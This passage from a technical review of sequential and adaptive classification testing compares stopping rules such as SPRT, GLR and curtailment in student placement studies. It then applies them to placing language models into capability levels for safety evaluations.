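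They then repeated the second experiment with recorded answers from 2,000 real respondents per questionnaire, who were prospective students or members of a market research panel and had completed the whole questionnaire. The computer simulated a sequential test by revealing each person's answers one at a time until the stopping rule was met. The reductions in length were close to those with generated answers.

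This check matters because real answers can depart from the formula, for instance when mood or a habit of choosing extreme options affects them. The agreement shows that such departures did not disrupt the stopping rule on these questionnaires. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a real respondent's true level is unknown and the nearest available standard is the classification from the full questionnaire. Replaying old answers also cannot test whether people would answer differently if the items came in another order.

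The purely simulated studies have a more basic limitation. The computer generates the answers from the same formula that the test uses to score them, so these studies show how a stopping rule behaves if the formula is correct. They usually also assume that the difficulty and discrimination of every item are known exactly, but in practice both are estimated from a sample of test takers. Suen (2022), in *A Comparison of Item Selection Methods and Stopping Rules*, notes that errors in these estimates can make a test seem more informative than it is and its standard errors too small. Suen found only one earlier study of how such errors affect classification tests, and it covered two categories.

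### Placement tests with adult students

The mathematics bank in Eggen's simulations came from Dutch adult basic education, where schools used a test to place new students in a beginners', intermediate or advanced course. In Eggen and Straetmans (2000), *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Classifying Examinees into Three Categories*, simulations with this bank suggested that an adaptive test would need at least 22% fewer items on average than the existing test.

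Straetmans and Eggen had already tried an adaptive test on students. For *Comparison of Test Administration Procedures for Placement Decisions in a Mathematics Course* (1997), they recruited 90 volunteers from three schools. The existing paper test gave students 15 items of average difficulty, then one of three sets of 10 items, depending on their score on the first 15. The researchers compared it with an identical test on a computer and with an adaptive test, which chose each item to suit the current estimate of the student's ability. All three tests had 25 items. Each student took two of them, with the pair and the order assigned at random.

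The trial found no clear sign that students with little computer experience did worse on a computer, or that item difficulties estimated from paper tests failed to hold on a screen. The researchers could not have checked for either problem with simulations. Average abilities on the three tests differed by at most 0.034, which is small compared with the 0.46 between the cuts and within the range of chance. Only 7 of the 180 sets of answers departed significantly from the formula's predictions, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance.

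The adaptive test was more precise for all 61 students who also took one of the other tests. Its average standard error was 0.109, compared with 0.128 for the paper test and 0.121 for the fixed computer test. In a placement test, this precision is useful because testing can stop earlier.

Straetmans and Eggen gave every student all 25 items and applied a stopping rule to the recorded answers afterwards. The rule ended a test once a 90% confidence interval excluded both cuts. It would have reduced the average length by 24%, from 25 to 19.1 items, though about half the tests would still have used all 25. An earlier version of their simulation study had predicted reductions of 25% to 45% compared with the paper test, so the result with real students was just below that range.

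Much of the shortfall occurs because the cuts are close together. At the typical standard error, a 90% interval extends 0.18 on either side of the estimate, so it fits between the cuts at −0.13 and 0.33 only if the estimate lies between about 0.05 and 0.15. More than 40% of the students who took the adaptive test had abilities between the two cuts, and the test could classify few of them before the last item.

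In 60 of the 61 adaptive tests, the stopping rule led to the same placement as the full 25 items. However, only about 30 tests stopped early, and the others could not show a change because they used all 25 items. One of the shortened tests gave a different placement, but with so few tests, the true rate of changes could be as high as 17%. The full test also only approximates the student's true level, and it shares most of its answers with the shortened version.

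The paired design could have provided stronger evidence by showing how often two separate tests placed the same student in the same course. But students scored 0.055 higher on average on their second test, whichever kind it was, and this gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). It is about an eighth of the width of the middle level, enough to move a borderline student into a higher course. Straetmans and Eggen therefore decided that comparing the placements would be meaningless, so the trial did not establish how often a sequential test with two cuts puts real students in the wrong course.

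## Choosing items and stopping early when there are several cuts

With one cut, the evaluator can rank the items by their information at that cut before the test starts. With two cuts, the best items depend on the model. If the cuts are at θ = 0 and θ = 2, items near 0 are best for a weak model and items near 2 are best for a strong one, but the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the model is weak or strong. This uncertainty also complicates any rule that stops a test early by predicting the remaining responses.

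### Where to aim the next item

The evaluator can pick the item with the most Fisher information midway between the cuts, at the cut nearest to the model, or at the current ability estimate. A fourth policy replaces Fisher information with Kullback–Leibler information, the same information distance that helps predict test length. Here it is the distance between two abilities $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ that the test has to tell apart. For item $i$ under the 2PL it is

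$$K_i(\theta_b\,\|\,\theta_a)=a_i(\theta_b-\theta_a)P_i(\theta_b)+\ln\frac{1-P_i(\theta_b)}{1-P_i(\theta_a)}$$

An SPRT stops when the log-likelihood ratio is extreme enough. Eggen therefore argues that choosing items with a large $K$ should end the test soonest, because they move that ratio most on average.

If the two abilities are the edges of one indifference zone, choosing items by $K$ or by Fisher information makes little difference. For a zone from −0.5 to 0.5, an item with $b=0$ has $K=0.46$ if $a=2$ and $K=0.12$ if $a=1$. Their Fisher information at θ = 0 is 1.00 and 0.25, which is nearly the same ratio. In Eggen's one-cut simulation, with a zone of 0.15 on either side and error rates of 5%, tests using any version of either measure took between 15.9 and 16.3 items.

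The choice of target matters more. Eggen compared nine selection rules in his two-cut simulation, with these results at error rates of 5%:

| Target of the next item | Measure | Average length | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability estimate | Fisher | 16.7 items | 89.9% |
| Nearest cut, judged from the score | Kullback–Leibler | 16.8 items | 90.1% |
| Nearest cut, judged from the score | Fisher | 16.8 items | 89.6% |
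| Both cuts at first, then the undecided one (two versions) | Kullback–Leibler | 17.0 items | 89.2% |
| Two fixed points, one near each cut (three versions) | Kullback–Leibler | 18.4–18.7 items | 87.9–89.5% |
| Nearest cut, judged from the ability estimate | Fisher | 21.8 items | 87.0% |

To find the nearest cut from the weighted score $S$, the computer picks the cut where the midpoint between the "below" and "above" boundaries is closest to $S$.

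The rules with two fixed points select items that best separate the two ends of the middle level. With cuts at θ = 0 and θ = 2 and items of discrimination 2, the best item for separating these two points has a difficulty of about 1.4. It provides information of 0.71 at the upper cut and 0.22 at the lower one, whereas an item whose difficulty equals a cut provides 1.00 at that cut. Such items separate low models from high ones well, but that distinction is rarely in doubt.

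Eggen attributes the poor result in the last row to early ability estimates, which are so rough that they sometimes point to the wrong cut. However, later simulations did not find the same penalty. Wouda and Eggen used the same item bank with a limit of 40 items, and their test took 20.1 items when it selected them at the cut nearest the estimate and 19.7 when it selected them at the estimate itself. In Suen's simulations, selecting at the nearest cut took slightly fewer items, 22.3 against 22.8. Eggen's 25-item limit may have left too few items to recover from a wrong start.

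In Wouda and Eggen's simulation, selecting items midway between the cuts made the test longer, at 22.9 items, but 91.9% of classifications were correct, compared with 91.2% when selecting at the nearest cut and 91.3% at the current estimate.

These differences are small partly because the cuts in that bank are only 0.46 apart and a typical item has a discrimination of about 3. An item midway between the cuts still has 89% of its maximum information at each, and an item at one cut has 64% of its maximum at the other, so no policy can waste many items. With cuts two units apart and a discrimination of 2, those figures fall to 42% and 7%. Suen's cuts were also close together relative to the steepness of the items, so Suen's conclusion that the selection method has little practical importance isn't a reliable guide for widely spaced tiers.

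When the policies perform equally well, practical reasons can settle the choice. Wouda and Eggen prefer selecting items at the current estimate because this uses more of the item bank, while selecting only at the cuts uses the same few items repeatedly. Using more of the bank makes it easier to balance content and to limit how often each item appears.

The item bank matters at least as much as the policy. Suen compared a bank of 300 items spread evenly over difficulties from −3 to 3 with one of 300 items concentrated around 0. Tests using the concentrated bank averaged 21.2 items instead of 23.6 and classified 91.3% of examinees correctly instead of 89.9%. The concentrated bank did better with every selection method, including the one that follows the ability estimate. Examinees far from every cut need few items anyway, so very easy and very hard items mostly go unused.

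Any policy that selects the most informative items also tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. Suen tested how much harm this does by estimating the item parameters from 1,000 simulated examinees instead of using the true values. The average test length went from 22.9 items to 22.0, and accuracy went from 90.5% to 90.8%. This is reassuring for item banks calibrated on a sample of this size, but a much smaller sample would produce larger errors, and Suen did not vary the sample size.

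### Stopping when the verdict is unlikely to change

If a test has a maximum length, the evaluator can sometimes know the final result before reaching it. *Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* gives the example of a questionnaire on which a total of 9 or more counts as positive. A respondent who scores 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 3 on the first seven questions already has 9 points, and later answers can't reduce the total, so the test can stop early, which is called curtailment. Stochastic curtailment also stops the test when the result could still change but is unlikely to. It comes from clinical trials, where researchers want to avoid exposing patients to further risk once the outcome is clear, and Finkelman adapted it to educational tests with one cut.

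Wouda and Eggen extended it to three levels. After each answer, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Check the ordinary boundaries of the paired-test rule, and stop if they give a level.
2. If the test has passed a minimum length, list the items that it would probably give between now and the limit of $N$ items.
3. For each cut, calculate $T_j$, the average final score of a model whose ability is exactly at the cut.
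4. If the model's score would stay below $T_j$ even with every remaining item right, record "below" for that cut. If its score already exceeds $T_j$, record "above".
5. Otherwise, estimate the probability that the final score will be below $T_j$. Record "below" if this probability is at least γ, for example 97.5%, and "above" if it is at most 1 − γ.
6. Stop if the verdicts identify one level. The middle level requires "above" at the lower cut and "below" at the upper one.

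Step 5 uses a normal approximation. If the model has a weighted score of $S_k$ after $k$ items, then

$$P(\text{final score below }T_j)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{T_j-S_k-\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}a_iP_i(\tilde\theta)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}a_i^2P_i(\tilde\theta)\big(1-P_i(\tilde\theta)\big)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tilde\theta$ is an assumed ability. Wouda and Eggen chose $\tilde\theta$ cautiously, taking the end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself.

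The sums in this formula run over items that the model has not yet seen. The evaluator knows which items these are when there is one cut and a fixed order, but has to guess when there are two cuts, because each answer can change the target of the next item. Wouda and Eggen ranked the remaining items by their information at the current estimate, took the top $N-k$ as the future items, and repeated this after every answer. According to Suen, the guess doesn't need to be exact, as long as the chosen items are representative of those that would follow.

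Suppose the limit is 25 items, every item has $a=1$ and a difficulty at the upper cut, and the indifference zone extends 0.2 on either side. The SPRT at this cut ends when successes and failures differ by 15, and $T_j$ is 12.5. If the model has solved 5 of the first 18 items, it can reach 12 at most, so the verdict "below" is certain. If it has solved 7, it must solve at least six of the last seven to change the verdict. A model whose true success rate equals the observed 39% has a 1.6% chance of doing so, but a model at the upper edge of the zone has a 10% chance. Whether the test stops therefore depends on the ability assumed. Finkelman's original version uses the edges of the zone, and a later, more aggressive version uses the current ability estimate.

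On an invented bank of 300 items with low discriminations, Wouda and Eggen's one-cut test saved between 6.9 and 13.1 items without losing accuracy. On the real mathematics bank it saved only 0.42 items, and accuracy was 95.05% with or without curtailment. Their results with two cuts on the real bank were:

| Target of the next item | Without curtailment | With curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the cuts | 22.9 items, 91.9% correct | 21.7 items, 91.1% correct |
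| Nearest cut | 20.1 items, 91.2% correct | 19.2 items, 90.7% correct |
| Current estimate | 19.7 items, 91.3% correct | 19.3 items, 90.9% correct |

Curtailment saves little on a good bank because it only helps tests that would otherwise run to the item limit, and highly discriminating items near the cut push the SPRT across a boundary long before then. When Wouda and Eggen tested this by removing every item with a discrimination above 3 and repeating the one-cut simulation, the saving rose from 0.42 to 2.71 items. The minimum length probably reduced the saving as well. Curtailment could not act before item 20, and the two-cut tests averaged about 20 items, so many must have ended before it could help.

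With two cuts, saving 0.9 items at the nearest cut lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Looser error rates may save more items for each point of accuracy lost. In Eggen's two-cut simulation, they saved 2.6 items and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, although his zones and maximum length were different.

### The generalized likelihood ratio

Where the SPRT compares the two edges of the indifference zone, the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) compares the best-fitting ability on each side of it:

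$$\lambda=\frac{\max_{\theta\ge\theta_2}L(\theta)}{\max_{\theta\le\theta_1}L(\theta)}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the probability of all the answers so far for a model of ability θ. If the ability estimate lies inside the zone, the best fits are the two edges, and the ratio is the same as in the SPRT. If the estimate lies above the zone, the numerator uses the estimate and the denominator uses the lower edge. If it lies below the zone, the numerator uses the upper edge and the denominator uses the estimate.

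The earlier example of a model with 4 successes in 20 items shows the difference. At the 50% cut, the SPRT total is −2.41, which has not reached the boundary at −2.94, so testing continues. The GLR compares the likelihood of a 55% success rate with that of the observed 20%. Its logarithm is −5.16, so the test stops and classifies the model as below the cut.

However, the GLR fits the ability to the answers, so Wald's boundaries no longer limit the error rate. Average accuracy can hide this drawback. In this example, the GLR classifies a model as "above" after four successes in a row, while the SPRT needs 15. A model at 45% has a 4.1% chance of starting with four successes. Its chance of over-classification within eleven items, counting all the ways of crossing the upper boundary, is 5.4%. This already exceeds the intended 5%, and later items add to it. An evaluator can require a minimum number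 of items or find stricter boundaries by simulation. Suen reports that Bartroff and colleagues used simulation to set the boundaries, while Thompson kept Wald's.

Wang, Chen and Huebner (2021), in *Stopping rules for multi‐category computerized classification testing*, extended the GLR to several levels. Their multi-category version (mGLR) calculates one ratio for each level $c$:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\max_{\theta}L(\theta)}{\max_{\theta\in\text{level }c}L(\theta)}$$

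In the mGLR, the levels exclude the indifference zones. Like Tartakovsky's test, it rules out levels one by one with a threshold of 1/α. If the ability estimate is inside a zone, the mGLR uses the paired-test rule instead. The numerator of its ratio is the best-fit likelihood, whereas Tartakovsky's is an average likelihood, so the mGLR lacks his test's error limit. For the 4 successes in 20 items, with a second cut at 80%, the ratio against the middle level is 174 for the mGLR and 38 for Tartakovsky's test.

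Wang and colleagues found in simulations that the mGLR made tests shorter than existing stopping rules did without reducing accuracy, and that curtailment helped further under certain conditions. Suen later repeated the comparison with two and three cuts, a limit of 50 items and nominal error rates of 5%. The table gives Suen's averages over all item banks, cuts and ability distributions. The last column adds the more aggressive form of curtailment, which uses the current ability estimate.

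| Zone on either side of each cut | Paired-test rule | mGLR | mGLR with curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.5 items, 91.7% correct | 31.1 items, 91.7% correct | 23.2 items, 90.1% correct |
| 0.2 | 27.2 items, 91.7% correct | 24.9 items, 91.5% correct | 19.8 items, 90.0% correct |
| 0.3 | 19.6 items, 90.9% correct | 19.4 items, 90.8% correct | 16.7 items, 89.5% correct |
| 0.4 | 15.7 items, 89.7% correct | 15.6 items, 89.6% correct | 14.6 items, 88.8% correct |

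The mGLR saves 11.4 items over the paired-test rule with the narrowest zones and almost none with the widest. With narrow zones, the paired-test rule compares two nearly identical abilities, so evidence builds slowly and many tests run to the limit. With wide zones, the ability estimate is more often inside a zone, where the two rules are the same.

The averages don't clearly support Suen's recommendation of the mGLR with curtailment as the best balance of length and accuracy. The paired-test rule with zones of 0.3 needs slightly fewer items than the recommended combination with zones of 0.2 and is more accurate (90.9% against 90.0%). With zones of 0.4, it is also shorter and slightly more accurate than the combination with zones of 0.3. An evaluator who only wants good average length and accuracy could therefore widen the zones and keep the simpler rule. The mGLR is more useful when the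 zones have to stay narrow, for example because a small misplacement would matter.

In simulations with one cut, *The stochastically curtailed generalized likelihood ratio* (Huebner and Fina, 2015) also found that combining stochastic curtailment with the GLR was more efficient than the SPRT, the curtailed SPRT or the plain GLR. This held across a wide variety of test designs, with no loss of accuracy.

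*A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing* (Haring, 2014) compares the SPRT, the GLR and Haring's own modified GLR (mGLR) in simulations with one, two and three cuts and limits of 40 and 60 items. Haring designed the mGLR to remove what he regarded as unnecessary error in the GLR. Both versions of the GLR gave shorter tests than the SPRT, with reasonably close overall accuracy. The mGLR's tests were shorter still when it selected items at the ability estimate instead of at the cuts. Suen found the opposite for the mGLR, though the difference was less than one item.

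Haring also broke accuracy down by ability level, and in the tests with several cuts it was unexpectedly low for all three procedures. Some of that is unavoidable, because adding cuts puts more ability levels close to a cut. In Suen's two-cut design, tests averaged 28.5 items when abilities clustered around a cut, yet only 77.5% of classifications were correct. When abilities clustered well away from both cuts, tests averaged 15.1 items and 98.2% of classifications were correct.

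### Reporting a test that reaches its limit

If a test reaches its maximum length without crossing enough boundaries, the evidence falls short of the standard set for the test. The evaluator can still force a decision by either of the two methods already described or, as Suen did, by choosing the level that contains the ability estimate. A verdict forced in any of these ways looks the same as one backed by the intended error rates.

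The evaluator should at least report how many tests ended this way and include them in the average length. Suen criticises Weissman's simulations for averaging the length of only those tests in which the SPRT reached a decision. Leaving out the longest tests understates the average.

A better option for a safety evaluation is to report only the boundaries that the test has settled. Suppose there are four levels, and the test at the first cut has ended "above", the one at the third has ended "below", and the one at the second is undecided. The verdict is "undetermined between levels 2 and 3". If the boundaries are in the right order, the undecided cuts are always adjacent, so the verdict is an unbroken range of levels. With two undecided cuts, the range covers three levels.

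Reporting a range keeps the error guarantee that a forced decision loses. Stopping at a maximum length can't make a wrong verdict at a neighbouring cut more likely, because it only removes later chances to cross the wrong boundary. The chance that the reported range excludes the true level is therefore still at most α + β.

In the earlier example with cuts at 50% and 80% and a limit of 100 items, the lower test would end undecided about 73% of the time for a model at exactly 50%. The upper test would nearly always have ended "below" by then, so the usual verdict would be "undetermined between low and middle". A forced decision would pick either level with roughly equal probability.

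The main objection to allowing an undetermined verdict is that a school still has to put each student in some course, and a developer still has to apply some set of safeguards. But the developer can apply the safeguards for the higher level until further testing settles the question, as with the in-between verdicts for overlapping levels. This also removes an incentive to run short tests, since otherwise a developer who gained from an undetermined verdict could get one by setting a low limit. The drawback is that some models from the lower level get safeguards they don't need, and this happens more often the lower the limit is. An undetermined verdict also shows which cut needs more items in the bank.

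Stochastic curtailment works poorly when undetermined verdicts are allowed, because it predicts which way a forced decision would go. In the example with a limit of 25 items, a model that had solved 7 of the first 18 had an upper total of −0.8. Curtailment based on the ability estimate would stop and declare the model below the cut. But each remaining answer can move the total by only 0.2, so seven more failures would bring it to −2.2, short of the boundary at −2.94. The SPRT can no longer reach either verdict within the limit. The evaluator could skip the last seven items and report the cut as undecided, or use them and raise the limit.

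## Sequential and adaptive tests run on language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested hundreds of language models with adaptive item selection or early stopping, mostly to estimate a score or rank the models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient benchmarking. According to the review, a stopping rule can be used to estimate a score precisely, compare two models reliably or find the best model within a fixed budget. It can also be used to accept a result, reject it, escalate it to a better judge or abstain.

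The survey's list does not include placing a model in one of several ordered levels. In the nearest case, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) discarded models below a single threshold and did not report how often this was a mistake. The survey's omission is only weak evidence that nobody has tried a test with several thresholds and stated error rates, because a survey of more efficient benchmarking might not cover studies of classification.

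Ling and colleagues compare eight representative adaptive methods. Five use earlier results to choose the next item, and three use them to decide when to stop. None does both, although an efficient test with several cutoffs would need to.

Most of these experiments replay recorded answers, as Gnambs and Batinic did with questionnaires. Replaying is less of a drawback with models than with people. When a model gets each question in a fresh context, its input doesn't include the earlier questions, so the order of the questions should not affect its answers.

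### From a precise score to a settled level

A test that stops when the interval around a score is narrow enough needs only one change to become a classifier. It has to stop when the interval lies within one level. Suppose the original rule requires an interval of ±$h$, the model is a distance $d$ from the nearest cut, and the indifference zone extends δ on either side of that cut. The interval may extend to the far edge of that zone, a distance of $d+\delta$. The number of items grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, which gives

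$$n_{\text{level}}\approx n_{\text{precision}}\left(\frac{h}{d+\delta}\right)^2$$

With $h=0.6$ and δ = 0.2, a model 1.0 away from the nearest cut needs a quarter as many items as before, and a model 0.1 away needs four times as many. The formula assumes that later items are as informative as earlier ones. The error limit also holds only if the intervals stay valid under repeated checking. The tests below that estimate ability or rank models use ordinary intervals, which lose their validity when checked repeatedly.

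### Tests that estimate ability

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models with multiple-choice questions from a national test for Chinese medical students. The bank holds 2,815 items, with 2PL parameters estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 students. The first item was random, and each later item was the one with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate. Testing stopped when the standard error of that estimate reached 0.3.

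The tests averaged 37 items and took 8.4 minutes, while the full bank took 6.9 hours. Every model also answered the full bank, and the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.988. In simulations with a slightly looser limit of 0.316 and a wider range of abilities, adaptive selection needed 58 items on average, compared with 89 for random selection.

The adaptive estimates agree with the full-bank estimates more closely than they should for such short tests. Both put the 38 models in the same order, even though six of the models lie between 0.93 and 0.99, where chance alone should have changed the order. The typical difference between the two estimates is 0.15, half what a standard error of 0.3 implies. MiniMax-M1 also has a higher adaptive estimate than o1-mini (1.83 against 1.43), although it solved 75% of its items and o1-mini solved 88%, and both tests should have drawn largely on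 the same hard items. The published figures don't explain these results, so the full-bank estimates are a safer basis for an example.

Zheng and colleagues set no cuts. Suppose an evaluator puts one at θ = 0, the level of an average student in the calibration sample, and another at θ = 1.5, which about 7% of students would exceed. Each indifference zone extends 0.2 on either side. At a standard error of 0.3, a 95% interval extends 0.59 on either side, and the formula gives these estimates for nine of the models:

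| Model | Ability (full bank) | Items until the standard error was 0.3 | Estimated items until the level is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.25 | 73 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 1.91 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.75 | 52 | 90 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.50 | 41 | 350 |
| GPT-4 | 1.29 | 38 | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.25 | 23 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 23 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.79 | 29 | 10 |

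By the same calculation, 23 of the 38 models would finish sooner than they did in the trial. The average would still rise from 37 items to about 65, because four models within 0.06 of the upper cut would take nearly half of all the items administered. The other 34 models would average 38 items. Without an indifference zone, even the full bank could not classify those four, because its 95% interval at that ability extends about 0.1 on either side. Intervals that stay valid under repeated checking would roughly double all these estimated item counts.

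The strongest models took the most items in the trial because the bank is too easy for them. The bank's average difficulty is −0.01 and its hardest item is at 1.44. For a model at 2.25, an item with $a=1$ and $b=0$ provides only a third of its maximum information. Newer models are probably further above the hardest item, so this bank could not support another cut at, say, θ = 3.

The method of estimating ability also matters near a cut. Zheng and colleagues start by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At a standard error of 0.3, this assumption pulls an estimate about 9% of the way towards zero, so a model with a true ability of 1.9 should get an estimate of about 1.73 on average. The pull makes under-classification at the high level more likely, which matters if that level triggers safeguards. The evaluator can avoid the pull by basing the interval only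 on the likelihood of the answers.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used recorded answers from a public leaderboard. For each of five benchmarks, the researchers calibrated the items on roughly 3,500 to 4,700 models and tested another 386 to 521 models. Their formula includes a guessing parameter. The test stopped when the standard error reached 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The following table gives the average distance between the adaptive test's ability estimate and the full-bank estimate on three of the benchmarks, which cover commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and everyday situations (HellaSwag).

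| Benchmark | Stop at 0.1 | Stop at 0.3 | 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 items, error 0.155 | 32 items, error 0.179 | error 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 items, error 0.064 | 30 items, error 0.071 | error 0.103 |
| HellaSwag | 41 items, error 0.157 | 30 items, error 0.165 | error 0.240 |

At the looser setting, nearly every test on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag ended at the minimum of 30 items, so these results provide little evidence about the stopping rule. Without that minimum, a classifier could probably use fewer items to place models whose ability is far from every cutoff.

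The stricter setting has a more serious problem for classification, because its stated standard error of 0.1 was too small on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. A true standard error of 0.1 would give an average error of about 0.08, but the average error on these two benchmarks was twice that. If the errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval would contain the full-bank ability only about two-thirds of the time, and a classifier that relied on it would make more errors than intended. One possible cause is that the test tends to select items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. Before using stated standard errors to decide a model's level, an evaluator should therefore check them against actual errors on held-out models.

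Li and colleagues also checked whether the calibration carries over to newer models. On ARC, a benchmark of science questions, they calibrated the items on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at the strictest setting. When they held out all models from the Mixtral family, the error was 0.091. Developers mostly want to classify new models, so the first test is closer to how they would use the method.

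A model's level can also depend on the scale on which the evaluator sets the cuts. Two models in this study both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because one solved more of the hard items. A cut at θ = 0.9 would separate them, while a cut on the percentage correct would put them in the same level.

An interval suits this formula better than a separate SPRT at each cut. With a guessing parameter, two SPRTs can in principle give contradictory results. A single interval avoids this because it can't lie entirely within two levels that don't overlap.

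### Tests that rank models

Some tasks, such as summarising a report, produce a graded score instead of a right or wrong answer. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory to scores between 0 and 1. The expected score μ follows a logistic curve in θ − $b$, and actual scores have variance $k\mu(1-\mu)$ around it, where $k$ measures the noise. Each item then provides information of about $\mu(1-\mu)/k$. At the average discrimination in the paper's data, $k$ is about 0.1, and an item matched to the model's ability provides about 2.5, ten times as much as a right-or-wrong item with $a=1$.

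They collected the scores of 21 models on five datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each round, they calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked the other four. The test gives each model at least ten items, then gives more only to neighbours in the ranking whose order is still uncertain, favouring the cheaper model of each pair. It stops when the order of every neighbouring pair is established with 95% confidence, or when the total cost reaches that of about 20 items per model.

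On average, the test used 87 items for four models, or 2% of a full evaluation. It put about 88% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for random sampling with the same number of items. Of the pairs it ordered with confidence, 99% were correct. However, it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full data, so much of the saving comes from leaving close pairs undecided. Without the budget limit, the test would have used roughly 30 to 100 items per model. The 2% also excludes the work of calibration, which the savings offset only after about 70 further evaluations.

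A ranking alone doesn't assign levels, since the best of four weak models may still be weak. To turn the ranker into a classifier, the evaluator can treat each cut as a rival model whose ability is known exactly. The confidence that a model lies above cut $c$ is then

$$P(\theta>c)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta-c}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and SE is the standard error of the estimate $\hat\theta$. This comparison is cheaper than ranking two models. If the gap is the same and all items are equally informative, placing one model relative to a cut takes a quarter of the items needed to order two models, because only one of the two positions is uncertain.

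Balkır and colleagues point out that their 95% confidence level applies to each comparison separately. With five models and four comparisons, the chance of ordering at least one pair wrongly can reach 18%. In a classification test, the error doesn't grow with the number of levels, but an evaluator who classifies five models has five chances to make a mistake. The ranker also recalculates its confidence after every item without correcting for the repeated checks, and a classifier would need that correction.

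### Tests that stop when a score is precise enough

The remaining experiments estimate a model's average score on a benchmark instead of its ability θ, so the cuts are also average scores. Arviv and colleagues replayed the answers of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on six benchmarks with about 14,400 questions in total. They used group sequential testing, a method common in clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and makes the interval at each one wider than a single check would need, so that the total error stays at 5%. In their version, every interval extends the same number of standard errors on either side, which is 2.41 for five checks instead of 1.96 for one.

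An interval of ±3 points required about 15% of the questions, ±2.5 points required 20%, and ±1.5 points required about half. Savings were smaller when the decision was close. One experiment tested whether a new model beat the current one by at least two points. Both models were among the top 15, and the test used 63% of the questions.

In the experiment with a single threshold, the test discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to ±2 points. It discarded 86 models early and used 30% of the questions overall, compared with 50% without the threshold. The size of this saving is uncertain, because Arviv and colleagues report elsewhere that measuring to ±2 points without any threshold takes about 30% of the questions.

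With several cuts, the test would stop once the interval contains none of them, and the total error would still be at most 5%. The benchmark limits how close together the cuts can be, because even the full set of questions gives an interval 2.7 points wide. A model within about 1.35 points of a cut may therefore remain unclassified. This affects 27% of the scale if the levels are ten points wide and 54% if they are five points wide.

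Checking results only after each batch also reduces how many questions a classifier can save. Arviv and colleagues started with 600 questions and added 100 at a time. Batches let a model answer many questions in parallel, and Ling and colleagues warn that testing one question at a time can take longer overall. But if a model is far from every cut, as GPT-4o mini is in the medical example, even a first batch of 100 would use about nine times as many questions as necessary. A small first batch followed by larger ones would suit a classifier better.

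The method in *CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of answers that someone has to mark. A small language model first supplies a rough prediction of whether each answer is wrong. The evaluator then marks answers chosen at random, with a higher chance for those where the prediction looks unreliable, and corrects the estimate for this uneven selection. Marking stops when a 95% interval, valid at every check, is at most five percentage points wide. The median number of marked answers was:

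| Task | Answers in the pool | Uniform sampling, no predictions | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| News topics (AG News) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

This saves only marking, because the model under test must still answer every question in the pool. That may suit the evaluator in the software-fault example, where expert marking probably costs much more than computing time.

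A classifier could stop far earlier than these tests did. With cuts at 50% and 80%, it could classify a model that scores 65% once the interval narrowed to ±15 points, which is six times as wide as in the table. By the inverse-square rule, that would take about 90 marked answers on MMLU, though the real number would probably be somewhat higher because these intervals are relatively wide at the start of a test.

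The interval in *CELEUS* includes a margin for the difference between the score on the bank and the score on all questions of the same kind. This margin is 0.4 points on either side for the MMLU bank, but it would be 8.5 points for a bank of 300 items, however many answers the evaluator marks. With a small bank, the evaluator can remove the margin by defining the levels in terms of the score on the bank itself, but the verdict then covers only those items.

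*CELEUS* also points out a flaw in an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which divides the items into groups. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes that these groups are fixed in advance, but in practice the method adjusts them in response to the results as they arrive. In a synthetic test designed to expose this weakness, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. A classifier built on such intervals could exceed its error limit for the same reason.

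Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always shorten a test. Hsu and Shekhar use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right, then choose the questions that should narrow its confidence sequence fastest. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better. They attribute this to wrong predictions and to selection that concentrates too heavily on a few questions.

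Their selection rule would also need a different target in a classifier. It selects questions that provide evidence against both ends of the current interval, but a classifier needs evidence only about cuts that are still undecided. If the interval runs from 55% to 85% and the cuts are at 50% and 80%, the lower cut is already settled. Further questions should help determine whether the score is above or below 80%, and raising the lower end of the interval from 55% to 60% would not help classify the model. Random selection was sometimes better even for the rule's original purpose, so an evaluator should compare any such rule with random selection before relying on it.

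## Whether language models meet the assumptions of the tests

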